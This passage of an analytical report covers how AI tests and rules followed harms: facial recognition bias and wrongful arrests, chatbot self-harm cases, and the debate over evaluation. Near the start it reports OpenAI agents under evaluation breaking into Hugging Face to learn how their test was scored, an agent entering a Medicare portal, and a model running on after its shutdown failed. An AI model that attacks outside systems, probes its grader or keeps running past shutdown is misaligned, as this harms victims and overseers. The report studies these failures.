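The victim therefore reported the attack before OpenAI had recognised its own part in it. Attribution was still quicker than in the chatbot cases, because OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and didn't dispute the result.

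On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hiding the answer key more carefully would therefore not remove that motive.

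OpenAI paused some training and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, behaved well in OpenAI's new simulation of the attack but not in a different simulation by the UK AI Security Institute. A test modelled closely on one incident can miss similar behaviour in other situations, just as OpenAI's long-conversation test may miss what the Habib family describes.

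Public authorities also responded. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, and the eight states cite the incident in their lawsuits. California's governor ordered an expert group to recommend stronger AI safety laws within two months and to advance work on a "kill switch" for the most capable models, according to Fladgate. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed its role, Axios reported, so it can't be a response to that disclosure.

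In September, Google, Anthropic and Meta confirmed containment failures of their own, and Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a portal for Medicare statistics in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. On 20 September, an automatic shutdown failed during another incident, and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

More disclosures may only mean that companies were searching their records more carefully. The failed shutdown is more informative because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have since been negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercial models. This would bring in testers with different methods, but it would not cover unreleased models, which caused the trouble in July.

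### How long the new tests and rules took

| Harm | Starting point | New test | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm after chatbot use | Setzer's death, February 2024 | OpenAI's long-conversation tests, October 2025: 20 months | California's SB 243, October 2025: 20 months |
| Sexualised images | Face-swapped videos, late 2017 | British plan to authorise testers, November 2025: about 8 years | Take It Down Act, May 2025: about 7½ years |
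| Attacks by agents under evaluation | Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's simulation, by early September 2026: under 8 weeks | Only a voluntary accord and a Californian review, September 2026: under 3 months |

The length of each delay depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's test came six months after Raine's death, and the EU ban began to apply 11 months after the Grok episode. Virginia's law on deepfakes came within two years of the first videos. The Hugging Face delay would be longer if counted from the Medicare incident in June.

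Even so, the Hugging Face case was the fastest to produce a test. The victim was a technology company that could detect a break-in and publicise it, and the agents belonged to a single developer, which could write the test itself. The developer also had a strong commercial reason to hurry because it wanted to release Astra. A teenager in distress has none of Hugging Face's resources, and the record of his conversations may stay private until his family sues.

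Legislators could act on images before testers did, because they can ban publishing them without evaluating a model. Rules for agents are harder to write quickly because legislators would have to decide what isolation and monitoring to require.

In the 20 months between Setzer's death and OpenAI's new tests, lessons also failed to pass from one company to another. Character.AI's product was different from ChatGPT, but every chatbot maker could have learned from Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024 that a vulnerable teenager might spend months talking to its product. When an airliner crashes, public investigators usually publish the cause so that other manufacturers and airlines can check for the same fault. No equivalent body investigates harms from chatbots, and a settlement like Garcia's produces no report that other companies can learn from.

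## Whether evaluation has reduced harm

A new test or rule shows that people have reacted to a harm, but the harm may still be just as common. To show that an evaluation reduced it, researchers have to measure the harm itself among the people it affects, before and after the evaluation. They need a comparison group without the evaluation, because the harm may have been declining anyway. They also need to trace how the result led to the change by finding out who read it and what they then did differently.

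Suppose a city tests its police force's facial recognition software, finds it unreliable on blurred photographs and tells detectives not to run searches on them. Wrongful arrests fall from 10 to 4 per 10,000 searches. In a similar city that did no testing, they fall from 10 to 7 over the same period, perhaps because both cities bought better cameras. The test then probably accounts for only about 3 of the 6 fewer wrongful arrests per 10,000 searches. If records show that detectives ignored the instruction, something other than the test must explain those 3 as well.

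Few evaluations come close to this standard. Amsterdam compared its Smart Check model with caseworkers before stopping it. But the repair to DNA screening addressed an attack that hardly anyone has tried, and New York's Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to count the applicants who were unfairly denied a job.

An AI product's test scores can improve without reducing harm. The developer may have trained it for the test, and even a real improvement can lead to more harm if customers respond by using the product more often, or for decisions they wouldn't have trusted it with before. Facial recognition is a good case study because researchers have measured its errors for years and some of the resulting harm is on record.

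### *Gender Shades* and the companies it named

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that guessed from a photograph whether someone was male or female. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well on them while often failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and grouped them by sex and skin type.

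The table gives the error rates from 2017 and the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, in percentage points, in 2017 and 2018.

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
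| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | 22.5 |

Microsoft's overall error rate was only 6.3%, which hid the much higher rate for darker-skinned women. Differences in photograph quality between countries didn't explain the gap. Among the fairly uniform South African portraits, Microsoft misclassified only darker-skinned women.

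The 2018 figures come from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first study had all released new versions within about 190 days of receiving their results. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates, which shows part of how its results led to changes. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had run the same test on them in 2017. They might have started out even worse and improved just as fast. But three companies made large improvements within months, mostly for the group the study had highlighted, which would be unlikely if the study had no effect.

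Scores also depended on which answers the testers counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but the rate in the re-test was 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

The re-test measured whether software labelled gender correctly, and mistakes about gender don't lead police to arrest people. The study may have affected policing more through publicity. Civil rights groups and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters about police use of facial recognition. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. The protests probably determined when the companies acted, and police could still buy from specialist firms.

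### What NIST measured

Police investigations mostly use identification, in which face recognition software compares one photograph with a gallery of many people. Verification is the simpler task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST published a study of how the errors of 189 algorithms differ between demographic groups. In verification, the algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

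Accuracy has since improved a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations with cooperative subjects. At that pace, the rates in 2026 would be about a sixteenth of those in 2018. Patrick Grother of NIST has shown that one company, Rank One Computing, made large, lasting gains between 2017 and 2026, but he lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

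The gaps between groups haven't closed. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives examples from identification. In one, false matches were about 200 times more common for women born in East Asia than for women born in Eastern Europe. In another, they were about 19 times more common for women born in West Africa.

Part of such a gap can come from unequal numbers of people from each group in the gallery. NIST's gallery had 94,115 women born in East Asia and 27,994 born in Eastern Europe, so the software had about 3.4 times as many chances to confuse an East Asian woman with someone similar. Dividing 200 by 3.4 leaves a gap of about 60. The gallery had only 10,675 women born in West Africa, so the same correction raises their gap from 19 to about 50. The calculation is rough because it assumes that false matches occur only within a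 group, but it suggests that the unequal numbers don't explain most of the difference.

NIST's examples also include an algorithm for which no group's rate is more than three times that of the East European women. A buyer who reads the results can therefore avoid much of the bias by choosing a different product. This is probably the tests' clearest practical benefit.

Even a very accurate product can produce many false matches if the gallery is large. If *f* is the chance that the software wrongly matches two particular strangers, and the gallery contains *N* people, then

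chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If *f* is one in ten million, a search of a 10,000-person watchlist gives a false match about once in 1,000 searches. In a gallery of 20 million people, the chance of a false match is 86% per search. An algorithm ten times as accurate would reduce this to 18%, which is still far too high to justify an arrest. Live systems normally use short watchlists, which may help explain why London's facial recognition trial had only one false positive.

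### Wrongful arrests after accuracy improved

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition errors, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he hadn't committed. The software had suggested him as a match for a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police had no other evidence to support the match. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. More recently, a Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home.

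These cases don't mean that better accuracy had no effect. The number of wrongful arrests depends on three things:

wrongful arrests = searches × share that point to the wrong person × share of those people whom police arrest

Suppose police run 10,000 searches, 20% point to an innocent person, and police arrest 1% of those people. That makes 20 wrongful arrests. If the software's error rate then halves but police run four times as many searches, there are 40. If a new rule also cuts the share of those people whom police arrest to 0.1%, there are 4. The real figures can't be worked out from the nine cases, which are only the ones that came to light, and a defendant who pleads guilty to get home sooner may never be counted.

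In an investigation, police may use face recognition software without a minimum similarity score. NIST considers this suitable when human reviewers judge the resulting list of most similar faces. But if the culprit isn't in the gallery, every face on the list belongs to an innocent person. The same can happen when the culprit is in the gallery but the photograph is poor. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that failures to find the right person depend strongly on image quality.

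A detective may then put the most likely candidate's photograph in a line-up. A witness who saw the culprit for a few seconds will tend to pick whoever looks most similar, and the software chose this candidate for the same reason. The line-up therefore seems to be independent evidence for the match, but it partly repeats the software's comparison. Better software can make this worse, because the innocent person it finds may look even more like the culprit. In some cases, police have also made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the match.

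Having an officer check the software's result is not enough. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than people, and that its mistakes are on difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them.

### Rules on how police use the results

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after an incorrect facial recognition match. He sued the city and reached a settlement in June 2024. The settlement bars police from arresting someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Before holding such a line-up, police need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit past cases in which police used facial recognition to help obtain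 an arrest warrant.

These rules address the steps that led to the arrests, but the arrests were too rare for their number to show yet whether the rules work. Detroit had three known cases between 2019 and 2023, or about 0.6 a year up to the settlement. At that rate, there would be about a 30% chance of two years without a case even if the rules had no effect. Counting how often detectives now drop a lead for lack of independent evidence would give an answer sooner.

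British police introduced a safeguard in response to a test, then reversed it. According to documents reported in the *Guardian* in December 2025, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software for searching the national database of custody photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the similarity score required for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

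In the National Physical Laboratory's results, also published in December 2025, searches at one setting for people who weren't in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. The government said it had bought a new algorithm with much less bias. Police already knew from the test that they could reduce the bias by using a stricter setting, but they chose to get more leads instead, some of which would have been correct.

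The table separates what testing can contribute from what depends on rules about use.

| Cause of a wrongful arrest | What testing can do | What a rule has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher error rates for some groups | Show developers what to fix and buyers what to choose | Restrict uses where the remaining gap is dangerous |
| A blurred or partly hidden face | Measure how much accuracy falls | Set a minimum quality for photographs |
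| A culprit who isn't in the gallery | Estimate how often the software suggests someone else | Require police to treat every match as an unconfirmed lead |
| A line-up based on the match | Very little | Require independent evidence first |
| Detectives who ignore contrary evidence | Nothing | Make a supervisor review the case before an arrest |

A regulator can also end a particular use. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. False matches led staff to confront customers and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. While the ban lasts, it prevents these false matches, however well the software scores on tests. A general ban on facial recognition would also end useful searches, such as those police in New Delhi used to identify almost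 3,000 missing children.

### The dispute over evaluation regimes

Some campaigners against the development of superintelligence argue that current evaluation of AI models does more harm than good. They say evaluators depend on AI companies for access and so hesitate to criticise them. They also object to testing on the assumption that a company may release a model unless someone proves it dangerous, because they think the company should have to prove it safe. Finally, they argue that evaluation takes money and talented people away from campaigns for binding rules.

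Leicht, who wants evaluation to succeed, adds that some organisations that run tests share funders with groups that lobby for mandatory testing. Opponents can easily present this as a conflict of interest. He also says that if a model deceives someone in a test, people who were already worried see a dangerous ability, while sceptics reply that the testers prompted it to deceive. The result can then strengthen both opinions without helping anyone write a rule.

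Defenders reply that a law restricting dangerous models needs some way to identify them. Drug regulation also developed in stages, and American law didn't require proof that new drugs work until 1962. Manheim defends imperfect tests, but accepts that information is worthless in a formal sense if it changes nobody's actions. The Ada Lovelace Institute takes a middle position. Its interviewees said that evaluations don't always change decisions to release a model, and the institute wants regulators to have the power to block unsafe models. It considers tests more ready for exploring risks and investigating particular companies than for deciding whether a product can go on sale.

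Facial recognition is relevant to the charge that tests provide cover. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells the technology, advertised its high fairness ranking from NIST and said customers could be confident "that they comply with the most demanding AI regulations in the world". The company is claiming more than the test supports. NIST warns that its figures for false matches don't generalise to other galleries, and a ranking can't show whether police follow the rules on line-ups. It is unknown whether any police force has relaxed its rules because of such a claim.

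The British case is better evidence for the critics, because police had a worrying test result and a partial remedy but still went back to the lower, biased setting. It also supports the defenders, because the public would have had much less reason to object without the test. If the chiefs would have kept the lower setting whatever the test found, the test did not help them decide, but it was still useful to a journalist or a court.

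The record on evaluators' dependence on developers is mixed. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products that anyone could use, so they didn't need the companies' goodwill and could name them. NIST tests algorithms that developers submit. Neither case shows whether evaluators of unreleased AI models soften their criticism to keep their access, because those evaluators can't get it as customers.

The record of facial recognition provides little evidence on whether alarming results help AI companies by publicising what their models can do. IDEMIA advertised its first places in NIST's accuracy rankings, but accuracy is what its customers are supposed to want. Critics of AI testing worry that a test of hacking or weapons knowledge makes a dangerous product more attractive. The record also can't settle who should bear the burden of proof when a mistake might be irreversible. Detroit could change its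 rules after three known wrongful arrests, but changing the rules afterwards would be too late if the first failure were a catastrophe.

The defenders overstate how much rules and refusals depend on tests. Evidence of bias helped campaigners argue against sales to police, and Detroit's officers now learn about error rates that researchers had to measure. But the city adopted its main rule, which requires independent evidence before a line-up, because of a lawsuit over an arrest. That rule would be sensible even if nobody had measured the software's accuracy.
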